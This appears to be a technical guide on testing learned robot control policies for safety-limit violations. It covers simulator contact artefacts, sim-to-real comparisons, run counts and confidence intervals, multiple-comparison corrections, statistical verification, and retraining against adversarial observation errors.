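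Isaac Lab's *PhysX Configuration*, a guide to NVIDIA's PhysX physics engine, gives example settings for a contact-rich task. With these settings, PhysX merges contact points within 25 mm of each other when it applies friction. Any two contact points on the end face of a 20 by 12 mm peg are within that distance, so the simulated peg may resist twisting less than a real one.

The collision shape can also differ from the displayed shape. MuJoCo displays a mesh with a hole correctly, but for collisions it uses the mesh's convex hull, which covers the hole like tightly stretched wrapping. If the socket is a single mesh, the peg will hit an invisible surface across the opening. The tester has to build the socket from several convex pieces instead.

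### How stiffness and step size change the peak

Suppose a 1 kg tool coasts into a fixture at 60 mm/s, under a force limit of 7.5 N. With a damping ratio of 0.2, the exact solution of the spring-and-damper equation has a peak force of

$$F_{\text{peak}} \approx 0.82\, v\sqrt{km}.$$

| Stiffness | Peak force | Deepest overlap | Rebound speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 N/mm | 6.0 N | 0.37 mm | 34 mm/s |
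| 20 N/mm | 7.0 N | 0.32 mm | 34 mm/s |
| 25 N/mm | 7.8 N | 0.29 mm | 34 mm/s |

With the stiffest fixture, the result changes from a pass to a violation, even though the tool's path changes by less than 0.1 mm and the tool rebounds at the same speed.

A simulator can only approximate this solution. The simplest method computes the force from the current overlap and speed, updates the speed, and then moves the tool. The next table shows its results for the 20 N/mm fixture. Each range covers every possible position of the tool at the step when the simulator first detects contact.

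| Steps per second | Peak force | Rebound speed |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5.4 to 13.4 N | 27 to 52 mm/s |
| 250 | 6.5 to 8.5 N | 31 to 40 mm/s |
| 500 | 6.8 to 7.6 N | 32 to 36 mm/s |
| 1,000 | 6.9 to 7.3 N | 33 to 35 mm/s |

At 120 steps per second, the tool moves 0.5 mm between steps, so it may already be 0.5 mm deep when the simulator detects the contact. The spring then pushes back with 10 N and the damper adds 3.4 N. A search that can shift the starting position by 0.5 mm could find this 13.4 N peak and report it as a violation, although the true peak is 7.0 N.

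The error does not show in the final position. If the arm later presses the tool against the fixture with a steady 3 N, the tool settles 0.15 mm deep at every step size in the table. A video or a success rate would also look normal.

More advanced solvers handle stiff contact better than this method, so these ranges don't directly apply to them. But long time steps are common. Isaac Lab's example runs at 120 steps per second, and Kim ran the ROBOGATE simulations at 60.

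### Checking a single violation

The tester starts from a state saved a few milliseconds before the contact and replays the recorded commands, so that only the contact calculation changes. The tester then runs the policy from the same state to see whether its reactions make a difference. The tester also has to adjust any delay, filter or action interval that the software counts in steps, because a ten-step delay lasts 10 milliseconds at 1,000 steps per second but only 5 at 2,000.

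| Check | If the violation stays | If it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the time step, then halve it again | The step was probably short enough | A peak that settles below the limit was a numerical error; one that doubles each time points to a rigid impact |
| Raise the number of solver iterations | The solver had probably converged | The original force was inaccurate, so keep raising the number until the force settles |
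| Vary stiffness within its measured bounds | The violation applies to the whole measured range | It applies only to some fixtures; find the stiffness at which it begins |
| Compare the overlap with force divided by stiffness | The force is consistent with the contact model | Look for bodies that started overlapping, a wrong shape or a wrong unit |
| Compare the raw and filtered force | The peak lasts long enough to pass the filter | The peak is brief; decide whether one that short can cause damage |
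| Repeat the test in a second simulator | The violation is not peculiar to one program | The simulators disagree, so a physical measurement has to decide |

A contact solver may stop iterating before its forces have settled. MuJoCo has an optional check that recalculates the forces from the resulting motion and records how far they differ from the solver's answer. In Isaac Lab, raising a single body's iteration count above the scene's maximum has no effect.

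The choice of solver can matter too. *Differences between PGS ad TGS solvers*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, quotes documentation on the two solvers in PhysX. By default, one computes friction only in the last three position iterations, and the other in every iteration. If a violation depends on friction, it is worth trying both. Algoryx's *Creating stable simulations* warns that large differences in mass also cause trouble for iterative solvers. This applies when an arm weighing several kilograms grips a 15-gram plastic peg.

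A tester can measure stiffness by pressing the tool slowly against the fixture and plotting force against displacement. The slope gives the stiffness, and repeating the test at several points gives its range. In the example, the violation begins at about 23 N/mm. If the measured range is 15 to 25 N/mm, only the stiffest fixtures are at risk. If the range is 15 to 20 N/mm, the violation at 25 N/mm is not evidence about this robot.

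A steady force of 7.5 N on a surface with a stiffness of 20 N/mm should make the simulated bodies overlap by about 0.38 mm, so an overlap of 2 mm would suggest an error. But even the expected overlap can be too large for the task. The gap around the peg in the example suite is 0.08 mm, so if the simulator represents the fixture's flexibility as overlap, the peg can sink into the wall by more than four times that distance. It may then tilt and slide where a real peg would wedge. A more realistic model mounts a stiff socket on a spring, so that the fixture moves instead of the peg sinking into it.

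PhysX has an optional stabilisation pass that, according to the Isaac Lab guide, corrupts the force readings of contact sensors. The guide recommends the pass only below 30 steps per second, but its example for contact-rich manipulation turns it on at 120 steps per second. A tester who copies that example may get wrong values for the force that the limit restricts. PhysX can also run out of memory for contacts when many simulations run at once on a graphics card, and it may then drop some contacts. It prints a warning when it runs out of memory, and a test that triggers this warning should be treated as invalid.

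Reproducing a violation in a second simulator is weak evidence that it is physically credible if both simulators use the same contact model. Genesis follows MuJoCo's conventions, and Newton can pass its contact settings to MuJoCo's solver, so comparing MuJoCo with PhysX is more informative. Before running the policy, the tester should make both simulators reproduce simple measurements from the real fixture, such as the force needed to press it in by 0.2 mm or to slide the peg along it. Otherwise, the simulators may disagree only because their settings differ.

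Passes near the limit need the same checks as reported violations. With a 25 N/mm fixture, the true peak is 7.8 N, but a coarse simulation can report less than 7.5 N. A tester who checks only the reported violations will remove false alarms but not find the missed violations, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

### Softer ground for a walking humanoid

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, tested policies in a second simulator with a different contact setting. They trained a humanoid robot, 180 cm tall and about 100 kg, to walk in Isaac Gym, then ran the frozen policies in MuJoCo. They compared three training methods: randomised physical parameters, random forces, and disturbances that depend on the robot's state.

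With nominal MuJoCo settings, all three methods followed speed commands about equally well. The team then set the time constant of ground contact to 0.1 seconds. At the same damping ratio, this makes the ground about 25 times softer than it is at MuJoCo's default of 0.02 seconds, because stiffness is inversely proportional to the square of the time constant. Three policies per method, each trained with a different seed, had to walk at 0.8 m/s for 60 seconds.

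| Training method | Falls in simulation | Walking on a real gym mat |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised parameters | All three, within 6 seconds | All policies fell |
| Random forces | Two, at 12 and 52 seconds | Some succeeded, others fell or veered off |
| State-dependent disturbances | None | All policies succeeded |

The falls cannot be attributed to the softer ground alone, because the team also made the terrain rough and changed the shape and mass of the feet in the same test. To isolate the effect of softness, a tester would have to change only the time constant, starting at 0.02 and raising it in small steps. Testing all eight combinations of softer ground, rough terrain and altered feet would also show whether softness matters more on rough ground.

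The methods ranked in the same order on a 6 cm thick gym mat as in simulation, which makes the simulated falls more credible. But the robot walked at only 0.4 m/s on the mat, and the simulated ground did not model the mat. The agreement therefore supports the ranking, but not any estimate of the stiffness at which the robot falls.

### Comparing violation rates on a physical robot

Peng and colleagues compared simulation and hardware directly by running three fine-tuned policies on two tasks, taking an object out of crowded tableware and opening a cabinet drawer without knocking anything over. They tested each policy on each task in the original scene and in changed scenes, where half the rollouts had a recoloured target and half had moved objects. This gave twelve combinations, or cells, each with 30 rollouts in simulation and 30 on a physical arm.

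Across the twelve cells, the correlation between simulation and hardware was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for compliant success, but only 0.09 for the violation rate. The table shows how many rollouts out of 30 had a violation, first in simulation and then on the physical robot.

| Task and scene | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tableware, original | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 4 |
| Tableware, changed | 0 → 17 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 16 |
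| Cabinet, original | 6 → 4 | 9 → 4 | 12 → 21 |
| Cabinet, changed | 4 → 19 | 6 → 14 | 9 → 4 |

In the changed tableware scenes, the simulation had no violations in 90 rollouts and the physical robot had 53. In the changed cabinet scenes, the simulation ranked the three policies in the reverse of their order on hardware. These violation counts don't support Peng and colleagues' conclusion that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. The conclusion does hold for compliant success, which ranked the policies the same way in simulation and on hardware in all four settings, but that measure also depends on how well a policy completes the task.

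A small range of rates can produce a low correlation even when a simulator is accurate. A violation rate of 25% measured in 30 rollouts has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Suppose the true rates are identical in simulation and on hardware, and vary between cells with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ percentage points. The expected correlation between the measured rates is then roughly

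$$r \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 8^2}.$$

The correlation is only about 0.2 if $\sigma$ is 4, because chance accounts for most of the differences between cells, but it rises to about 0.9 if $\sigma$ is 25. Compliant success had such a wide range, from 0 to 80% in simulation and 0 to 87% on hardware, which raised its correlation.

The simulated violation rates were zero in all six tableware cells and ranged from 13 to 40% in the cabinet cells, a spread not much wider than chance alone could produce. This limited variation explains only part of the mismatch with hardware. The hardware rates ranged from 0 to 70%, far more than chance would produce, and the simulation did not reproduce those differences. Among the cabinet cells alone, the correlation between simulated and hardware rates, calculated from the published counts, is 0.02.

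The same unsafe behaviour can still occur in simulation and on the physical robot. GR00T N1.6, for example, sometimes knocked an object over before opening a drawer in both settings. The policy determines the arm's path, but whether a touched object falls depends on details of the contact. A cup pushed at a height $h$ tips instead of sliding if the friction coefficient exceeds $r/h$, where $r$ is the radius of its base. For a base radius of 3 cm and a push at 8 cm, the threshold is 0.375. If the coefficient is 0.35 in the simulator and 0.40 on the real table, the same slow push would tip the cup every time in reality but never in simulation.

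The simulated and physical tests also differed in ways unrelated to contact. The physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and a person judged violations on hardware while a program judged them in simulation. Low violation counts may also reflect inactivity. GR00T N1.6 had only 4 violations in the changed cabinet scenes on hardware, but it completed the task just 3 times. Recording the engagement rate and peak contact force on the physical robot would help separate these explanations.

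### A policy that failed in another simulator

The drop was much larger in Kim's comparison of simulators. GR00T N1.6, fine-tuned on tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, completed 97.65% of those tasks in MuJoCo but none of ROBOGATE's 68 pick-and-place scenarios in Isaac Sim. A scripted controller completed all 68, so the scenarios were feasible.

Kim attributes the drop to differences in image rendering, contact physics, and objects and scenes. Kim also says that the environment, camera, instructions and starting conditions were the same in both simulators, but elsewhere lists different object shapes, materials, table layouts and camera positions. If the scenes did differ, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the simulator.

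Contact physics is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures, because all 68 were missed grasps, which Kim defines as the gripper closing without touching the object. Errors in friction or contact stiffness can make an object slip or break, but they have no effect on an object the gripper never touches. It is more likely that the policy misjudged the object's position or the software moved the arm the wrong distance.

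Kim's software multiplies each position command from the network by 0.02 m. If the training data assumed 0.05 m, for instance, the gripper would cover only 40% of the intended distance. The scripted controller's success does not rule out such an error, because that controller calculates its own movements without using the network's commands or camera images. Changing simulators doesn't necessarily make a policy fail. The humanoid policies of Cha and colleagues, which use joint and body sensors but no cameras, kept walking when they were transferred from Isaac Gym to an unperturbed MuJoCo.

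The result is also weak evidence about safety. The fine-tuned network scored 49 out of 100 on Kim's scoring system, partly because it had no collisions, but it never grasped an object.

To separate the causes, a tester could rebuild one LIBERO scene in Isaac Sim with the same shapes, camera positions and control settings. Replaying the commands from a successful MuJoCo rollout would show whether the arm still reaches the object. The tester could then run the policy in all four combinations, with either simulator computing the motion and either one rendering the camera images. If success depends on which simulator renders the images, the policy is sensitive to rendering. If it depends on which one computes the motion, the tester can look for the first step at which the arm's motion differs between the two. A difference that appears before the gripper touches anything points to the arm's control,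 and one that begins at the first touch points to contact.

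## How many runs are needed and what they can show

A violation that passes the contact checks shows that the policy can break its limit. To find out how often it does, a tester has to count violations over many runs. The number of runs depends on whether the aim is to show that the rate is low, to measure it or to compare it with another rate.

### When no run breaks the limit

If a policy's true violation rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all stay within the limit is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

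$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The walking robot tested by Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues broke none of its strict constraints in 5,000 rollouts, so the upper bound on its violation rate is about 0.06%. This bound applies only to that policy on easy rough terrain.

The runs must also be independent. If a deterministic simulator replays 50 saved starts 100 times each, only 50 of the 5,000 rollouts are distinct, and the bound rises to 5.8%. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that trials on a physical robot may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous session. For example, a gripper pad that wears down during the day affects every later trial.

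The same survey gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials. A robot that stays within its limit 20 times in a row could still have a violation rate of 16.8%. This bound comes from a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side. The one-sided formula above gives 13.9% for the same runs, so testers should state which kind of bound they used.

To show with 99% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%, the tester needs at least 459 runs with no violations, since 459 is the smallest $n$ for which $0.99^n \le 0.01$. A plan that tolerates one violation needs 662 runs, and one that tolerates two needs 838. The tester has to choose the plan before the first run, because extending a 459-run test to 662 runs after seeing a violation gives the policy two chances to pass.

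The 459-run plan requires relatively few runs but rejects many good policies. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, passes only about 10% of the time.

### Measuring a rate

The standard error of a rate $p$ measured over $n$ runs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. He and Deng ran 32 rollouts for each combination of policy and condition. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a single combination gives only a rough estimate.

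Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the usual 95% interval, but it works badly for rare violations. With one violation in ten runs, it extends from −9% to 29%, and with none it has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For $s$ violations in $n$ runs, and with $z = 1.96$, it runs from $c - h$ to $c + h$, where

$$c = \frac{s + z^2/2}{n + z^2}, \qquad h = \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{s(n-s)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

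One violation in ten runs then gives an interval from about 2% to 40%.

Many published tests use few trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reviews 113 papers on methods for robot hands. Of the 89 that include physical experiments, 19 don't report the number of trials. Among the 39 papers with a fixed number of trials per task or condition, the most common number is ten. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated manipulation benchmark, also uses ten rollouts per task, but treats single-task results as coarse indicators. It recommends at least 100 rollouts for conclusions about one task, which narrows the interval around a 50% success rate from about ±30 percentage points to ±10.

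### Comparing two conditions

Suppose violations occur in 1% of nominal runs and 3% of perturbed ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the tester needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.039}{0.02^2} \approx 760$$

runs in each condition. A rise from 20% to 40% needs only about 80. Small changes in rare violations are expensive to detect, which is one reason to compare margins as well.

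Pairing can reduce the number. The tester runs each saved start once under each condition and looks only at the pairs with different outcomes, because the others don't show which condition is worse. If $d$ is the share of such pairs and $\Delta$ the difference between the two rates, the required number of pairs is about

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-\Delta^2}\big)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

If every start that fails in the nominal condition also fails under the perturbation, $d$ is 2% and the test needs about 390 pairs. If no start fails in both conditions, $d$ is 4% and the test needs about 780 pairs, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs. A small pilot can show which case is closer to the actual one.

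*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* uses the same kind of calculation for physical robots. Separating two policies whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points takes 57 pairs of runs, with one run per policy in each pair, if the two outcomes differ in 30% of pairs. The 30% is an acknowledged assumption, since the literature does not report this rate. Comparing two policies this way on three tasks, with another 100 trials per policy and task on unfamiliar objects, would take 942 physical runs, or about 16 hours at one minute each.

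### Why more rollouts cannot replace training seeds

Rollouts of one policy show how that policy behaves. To support a claim about a training method, the tester also needs to know how much policies trained with that method vary across seeds.

In He and Deng's main test, each of the five policies ran 1,152 rollouts, for 5,760 in total. Compliant success averaged 85.8%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points between seeds. Treating all rollouts as independent would give a 95% interval of about 85% to 87%. He and Deng instead treat the five seeds as the sample, which gives an interval of about 76% to 95%.

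With $S$ seeds and $n$ rollouts per seed, the standard error of the average is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{p(1-p)}{S\,n}}.$$

More rollouts shrink only the second term. Even with unlimited rollouts, five seeds with a spread of 7.7 points would leave a standard error of 3.4 points. A factory that will install one particular trained policy has less need for multiple seeds, because it needs only that policy's violation rate and can estimate it from rollouts alone.

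If a tester runs a policy 100 times on each of ten fixtures, the sample size for a claim about fixtures in general is ten, not 1,000. For unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends 20 objects with five trials each for a first screening, and 93 objects for an estimate within ten percentage points.

### What five seeds can prove

A sign-flip test compares two training methods without assuming any particular distribution. For each seed, the tester subtracts one method's result from the other's. If the methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so five differences have $2^5 = 32$ equally likely combinations of signs. The most extreme results are those in which all five differences have the same sign, and there are two of these. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

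$$\frac{2}{32} = 0.0625,$$

which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the differences are. Six seeds lower the minimum to 0.031.

This limit affected He and Deng's results. In difficult conditions, their policy had a compliant success rate of 72%, compared with 19% for the fixed-gain controller. A paired t-test, which assumes roughly normal differences, gave a corrected p-value of 0.0075, but the sign-flip test could not give one below 0.0625. The 53-point gap is still convincing. With a five-point gap, the conclusion would depend heavily on the normality assumption, which can barely be checked with five values.

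### Many comparisons and early stopping

A suite with six factors, each tested at a low and a high value, has 12 comparisons with the nominal condition. If none of the changes has any effect and the tests are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm among $m$ comparisons at or below 5%. The tester sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.20, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two are significant and the third is not, although it is below 0.05. The tester must fix the list of comparisons in advance, because dropping non-significant ones afterwards would loosen the thresholds.

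Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one causes a similar problem. Five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. Sequential tests adjust their thresholds so that the tester can check as often as needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends them from yes/no outcomes to graded scores. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, establishing one difference took 80 trials when each was scored as a success or failure, and 18 with a continuous score.

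For a safety test, the margin would be a natural graded score, but comparing average margins can be misleading about which policy breaks the limit more often. A policy that usually has a margin of 2 N but breaks the limit in 3% of runs has a higher average than one that always keeps 0.5 N. Margins can show in few runs that a perturbation has changed the policy's behaviour, but violations still have to be counted separately to estimate their rate.

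### From a test suite to everyday use

Every violation rate is an average over some mix of conditions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines performance as an average over a stated distribution of environments, which can include objects, lighting and starting poses. A near-boundary suite, like Kim's boundary-focused sampling, deliberately uses a different mix from everyday operation.

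Suppose a robot spends 10% of its runs near a limit, where 20% of them break it, and the other 90% in easier conditions, where 0.5% do. Its overall rate in use is

$$0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.005 = 2.45\%.$$

A suite with equal numbers of runs in the two groups gives 10.25%, more than four times as much, even though every individual result is correct.

The tester can correct for this by weighting each run by its condition's share in use divided by its share in the suite, which is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 near the limit and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 elsewhere. Averaging the weighted violations gives 2.45% again. With 500 runs in each group, the standard error is about 0.34 points, compared with 0.49 points for 1,000 runs drawn from everyday use. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the easier conditions, because each violation there counts nine times as much as one near the limit. A tester who wants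 the overall rate should therefore put somewhat more than half the runs in the easier conditions.

Calculating the overall rate requires knowing how often each condition occurs. If the robot spends 5% of its runs near the limit instead of 10%, the overall rate is 1.5%, and if it spends 20%, the rate is 4.4%. The tester cannot determine the right share by running more simulations, and needs production logs or measurements of the parts and fixtures in use. Without them, the tester can only report the rate for each group.

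Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, apply the same idea to starting states that vary continuously. They first learn where failures are likely, then draw a share $\alpha$ of the test starts from that region and the rest from the nominal distribution. This keeps each run's weight below $1/(1-\alpha)$, so no single run can dominate the estimate.

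The binomial bounds above don't apply to weighted runs, because each result is now zero or a weight instead of zero or one. Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement. With confidence $1-\beta$, the true rate is at most

$$\bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W_{\max},$$

where $\bar Z$ and $\hat V$ are the mean and variance of the weighted results, $N$ is the number of runs and $W_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight. For the robot above, with 1,000 runs drawn at random from the even mixture, the 95% bound is about 4.9%, twice the estimate. If no run had broken the limit, the bound would still be 1.6%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 unweighted runs. In their braking example the weighted bound approached the true rate faster than the binomial one as the number of runs grew, but in a small test it can be much looser.

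Reweighting becomes fragile when the perturbation changes at every step, because a rollout's weight is the product of its steps' weights. If each of 300 steps has a weight of 1.05, the rollout has a weight of more than two million. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that such products can become very large and that resampling cannot recover scenarios the tester never selected.

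### Verifying a policy over a region

Statistical verification tests a policy on random scenarios drawn from a stated distribution and certifies it only if none produces a violation. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) applies this method to a cart balancing a pole and to a four-rotor drone. Each scenario combines a starting state, drawn uniformly from an ellipsoid, with a sequence of disturbances. A policy that passes has, with 99% confidence, at most a 1% chance of breaking a constraint or earning less than a stated reward.

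If a scenario causes a failure, the method adds it to the training scenarios, adjusts the policy and restarts verification from scratch. After a success, it enlarges the region and repeats the process. The final regions had 6.14 times the original volume for the cart and 224 times for the quadrotor. Because the cart has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve, both increases correspond to axes about 57% longer on average.

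The measured violation rate depends strongly on the region from which scenarios are drawn. A standard reinforcement-learning policy for the quadrotor broke a constraint in 8.6% of scenarios from the original region and 18.7% from the enlarged one. In twelve dimensions, 72% of an ellipsoid's volume lies in the outermost tenth of its radius, so uniform sampling places most scenarios near the region's edge.

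The 1% is also an average over the region. If a policy always fails in a corner that makes up 0.2% of the volume, it still has about a 40% chance of passing all 459 runs. A robot that regularly starts in that corner would then fail every time it starts there, despite its certificate.

Restarting from scratch prevents old runs from counting towards a new policy, but every attempt is another chance for an unsafe policy to pass by luck. With 50 attempts, each by a policy whose true failure rate is just above 1%, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. Keeping that chance at 1% takes 848 runs per attempt instead of 459.

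A policy can fail verification even if its violation rate is well below the limit being tested, because one violation is enough to fail. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, checked 25 publicly released policies for simulated walking and hopping robots, and 19 failed to stay in the states that the simulator classes as healthy. This doesn't show that those 19 policies have violation rates above 1%. A policy with a true rate of 0.1% would fail a test of 459 runs more than a third of the time.

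The certificate covers only the simulated robot. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) flew two types of verified policy on a physical quadrotor. The fully learned type completed the course. The other type, which added a learned correction to a fixed controller based on an approximate model, crashed at both control frequencies. They attribute the crashes to differences between that model and the real quadrotor.

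### Confirming the worst case with fresh runs

Reporting the highest rate in a suite exaggerates the danger, because the worst result is partly bad luck. Suppose all 45 cells of the insertion suite have a true violation rate of 10%, and the tester runs each cell 32 times. The worst cell will have about seven violations on average, a rate of about 23%. A reader who sees only that cell would conclude that its combination of perturbations more than doubles the risk.

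To check the first result, the tester keeps the policy and perturbation unchanged, sets the number of new runs in advance, and draws new starts and sensor noise. If the true rate is 10%, 100 new runs have a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a second result near 23% would be unlikely to occur by chance. The reported estimate should use only the new runs. The same applies to a falsification search, which tries thousands of perturbations and keeps the most harmful.

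Selection can also make a policy look safer than it is. If a team compares ten saved versions of a policy on one suite and keeps the one with the fewest violations, that version's measured violation rate is probably lower than its true rate. He and Deng avoided this by using the final version from each training run and evaluating it on starts not used for training or selection.

### A reporting checklist

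Readers can recompute every rate and interval if the published data has one row per run, giving its start, perturbation, outcome and lowest margin. The example rows below describe an invented test of the insertion policy.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Final version from each of five training seeds, frozen before testing |
| Constraint | Force along the peg below 7.5 N, read 1,000 times per second, no filter |
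| Conditions | Nominal plus 44 perturbed cells, with the size of each change and the range used in training |
| Starts | 1,000 saved starts, the same for every policy and cell |
| Plan | Number of runs, success criterion and stopping rule, all fixed before the first run |
| Excluded runs | Three with overlapping bodies at the start, rerun from new starts |
| Counts | Runs, engaged runs, completions, violations and compliant successes, for each policy and cell |
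| Severity | Lowest margin and longest violation in each run |
| Uncertainty | Six violations in 1,000 runs of one policy: 0.6%, 95% Wilson interval 0.3 to 1.3%; spread between seeds given separately |
| Comparisons | 44 cells against nominal, with Holm's correction |
| Search | 10,000 simulations to find the worst case, then 500 fresh runs to estimate its rate |
| Rate in use | 10% of insertions near the limit, from six weeks of production logs; overall rate also given for 5% and 20% |
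| Simulator | Software version, time step, solver settings, and measured contact stiffness |
| Physical test | Number of trials, who judged violations, and whether that person knew which policy was running |

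## Repairing a controller and testing it again

A tester who has found real violations can change how the policy is trained, or leave the policy alone and correct its actions while the robot runs.

| Repair | What changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter limit in training | The policy learns to stay further from the real limit | Slower work, or none if the task needs the force |
| Training on perturbations | Training includes the conditions that caused violations | More simulation, and often a lower reward |
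| Optimising against a set of dynamics | The policy has to meet the limit under the worst physics in the set | Harder training and more caution |
| Runtime filter | Software replaces unsafe actions just before the robot carries them out | A model and good sensor readings at every step |

### Training with a stricter limit

Lowering the cost limit $\kappa$ reduces how often a policy may break the constraint, but doesn't make it stay farther from the constraint boundary. Liu and colleagues' basic Drone-Run policy had an average cost of 0.00 in normal tests, so it would already have satisfied any lower cost limit, yet its average cost was 79 under observation errors chosen to maximise cost.

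A more useful change is to start the penalty at a lower force. In the earlier example, a 1 kg tool struck a fixture at 60 mm/s, and the force limit was 7.5 N. The force peaked at 7.0 N on the softer fixture (20 N/mm) and at 7.8 N on the stiffer one (25 N/mm). If training uses the softer fixture and a limit of 6.5 N, the policy has to slow to about 56 mm/s. The peak on the stiffer fixture is then 7.3 N, which is within the real limit, and the approach is only 7% slower.

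This works because the policy controls the speed of impact. In the opening peg example, friction alone requires a push of 8.4 N, so a policy trained with a limit of 8 N could comply only by not inserting the peg.

There is little direct evidence for this repair. The closest evidence comes from tests by Fan and colleagues, in which slower CarRun policies withstood all but the largest observation errors. But those policies were slower because of a different training method, not a deliberately stricter limit.

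### Training on observation errors

Liu and colleagues repaired their policies by adding observation errors during training. In each round, the policy acts on false observations, the learning algorithm updates it from the resulting rollouts, and the program updates the estimates of future cost or reward that it uses to choose the errors. The errors start small and grow, because full-sized errors at the beginning can stop the policy from exploring. Choosing an error at every step adds a lot of computation to data collection, and Liu and colleagues warn that training may become unstable in complex problems.

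Each version was trained with five seeds and tested in 50 rollouts per seed. The errors had the same maximum size in training and testing. The table compares the basic policies with those trained on random noise and those trained on cost-maximising errors. The cost limit is 5.

| Task | Reward without errors, basic → cost-trained | Cost under cost-maximising errors: basic / noise-trained / cost-trained | Cost-trained, under reward-maximising errors |
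|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 → 506 | 184 / 184 / 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 → 263 | 79 / 0.0 / 3.0 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 → 615 | 66 / 55 / 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 → 270 | 39 / 71 / 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 → 310 | 24 / 13 / 0.9 | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 → 122 | 67 / 36 / 1.9 | 9.0 |

On Car-Run, training on random noise gave no protection against the cost-maximising errors, while training on those errors removed the violations but reduced reward by 10%. The reduction was 40% on Car-Circle and 56% on Drone-Circle. The target circle is wider than the safe region, so a policy that stays further inside the region probably also follows the circle less closely.

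In Drone-Run, training with random noise removed one weakness but introduced another. The cost under cost-maximising errors fell from 79 to 0.04, but the cost under adaptive action-changing errors, which had barely affected the basic policies, rose from 1.8 to 31. The noise-trained policies also had a cost of 33 under reward-maximising errors.

The last column of the table also shows that on five of the six tasks, the "cost-maximising" errors were not the worst possible. The cost-trained policies met the limit under those errors but exceeded it under the reward-maximising ones. In theory, a policy that meets the limit under the errors that truly maximise cost also meets it under every other error of that size. The program chooses the "cost-maximising" errors using a neural network's estimate of future cost, which can be wrong.

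### Later tests of the hardened policies

In 2026, Fan and colleagues ran their own search, which needs no access to a policy's network, against the policies Liu and colleagues had released. For each task, three of these policies were trained with another kind of repair, a penalty on how much the policy's actions change when its observations change slightly. Each cell of the table gives one policy's mean cost over 50 rollouts.

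| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Cost-maximising errors | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Reward-maximising errors | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Penalty on changed actions | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Same penalty, cost-maximising errors | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Same penalty, reward-maximising errors | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded, almost no reward |

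On DroneRun, all three policies trained on observation errors did worse than the basic one. The errors were up to 0.10, twice the size used in the original car training and four times the size used for the drones, so these results don't contradict those of 2022, but they do show that the protection may not extend far beyond the training range. Under random errors on CarCircle, the same three policies had costs of only 0.1 to 15, compared with 48 for the basic policy, so a retest with random noise alone would have made the repair look successful.

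The penalty combined with cost-maximising errors did best, but on DroneRun that policy earned a reward of 553 without errors, compared with 1,137 for the basic policy. Its cost of 0.8 on CarCircle is also hard to trust, because it rose to 7.5 when the search could use the policy's gradients. In the 2022 tests, policies with this kind of training had an average cost of 91 on the same task under cost-maximising errors half as large. The released policy may be unusually good, or the newer search may have missed its weak points.

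### Retraining on the failures that a test found

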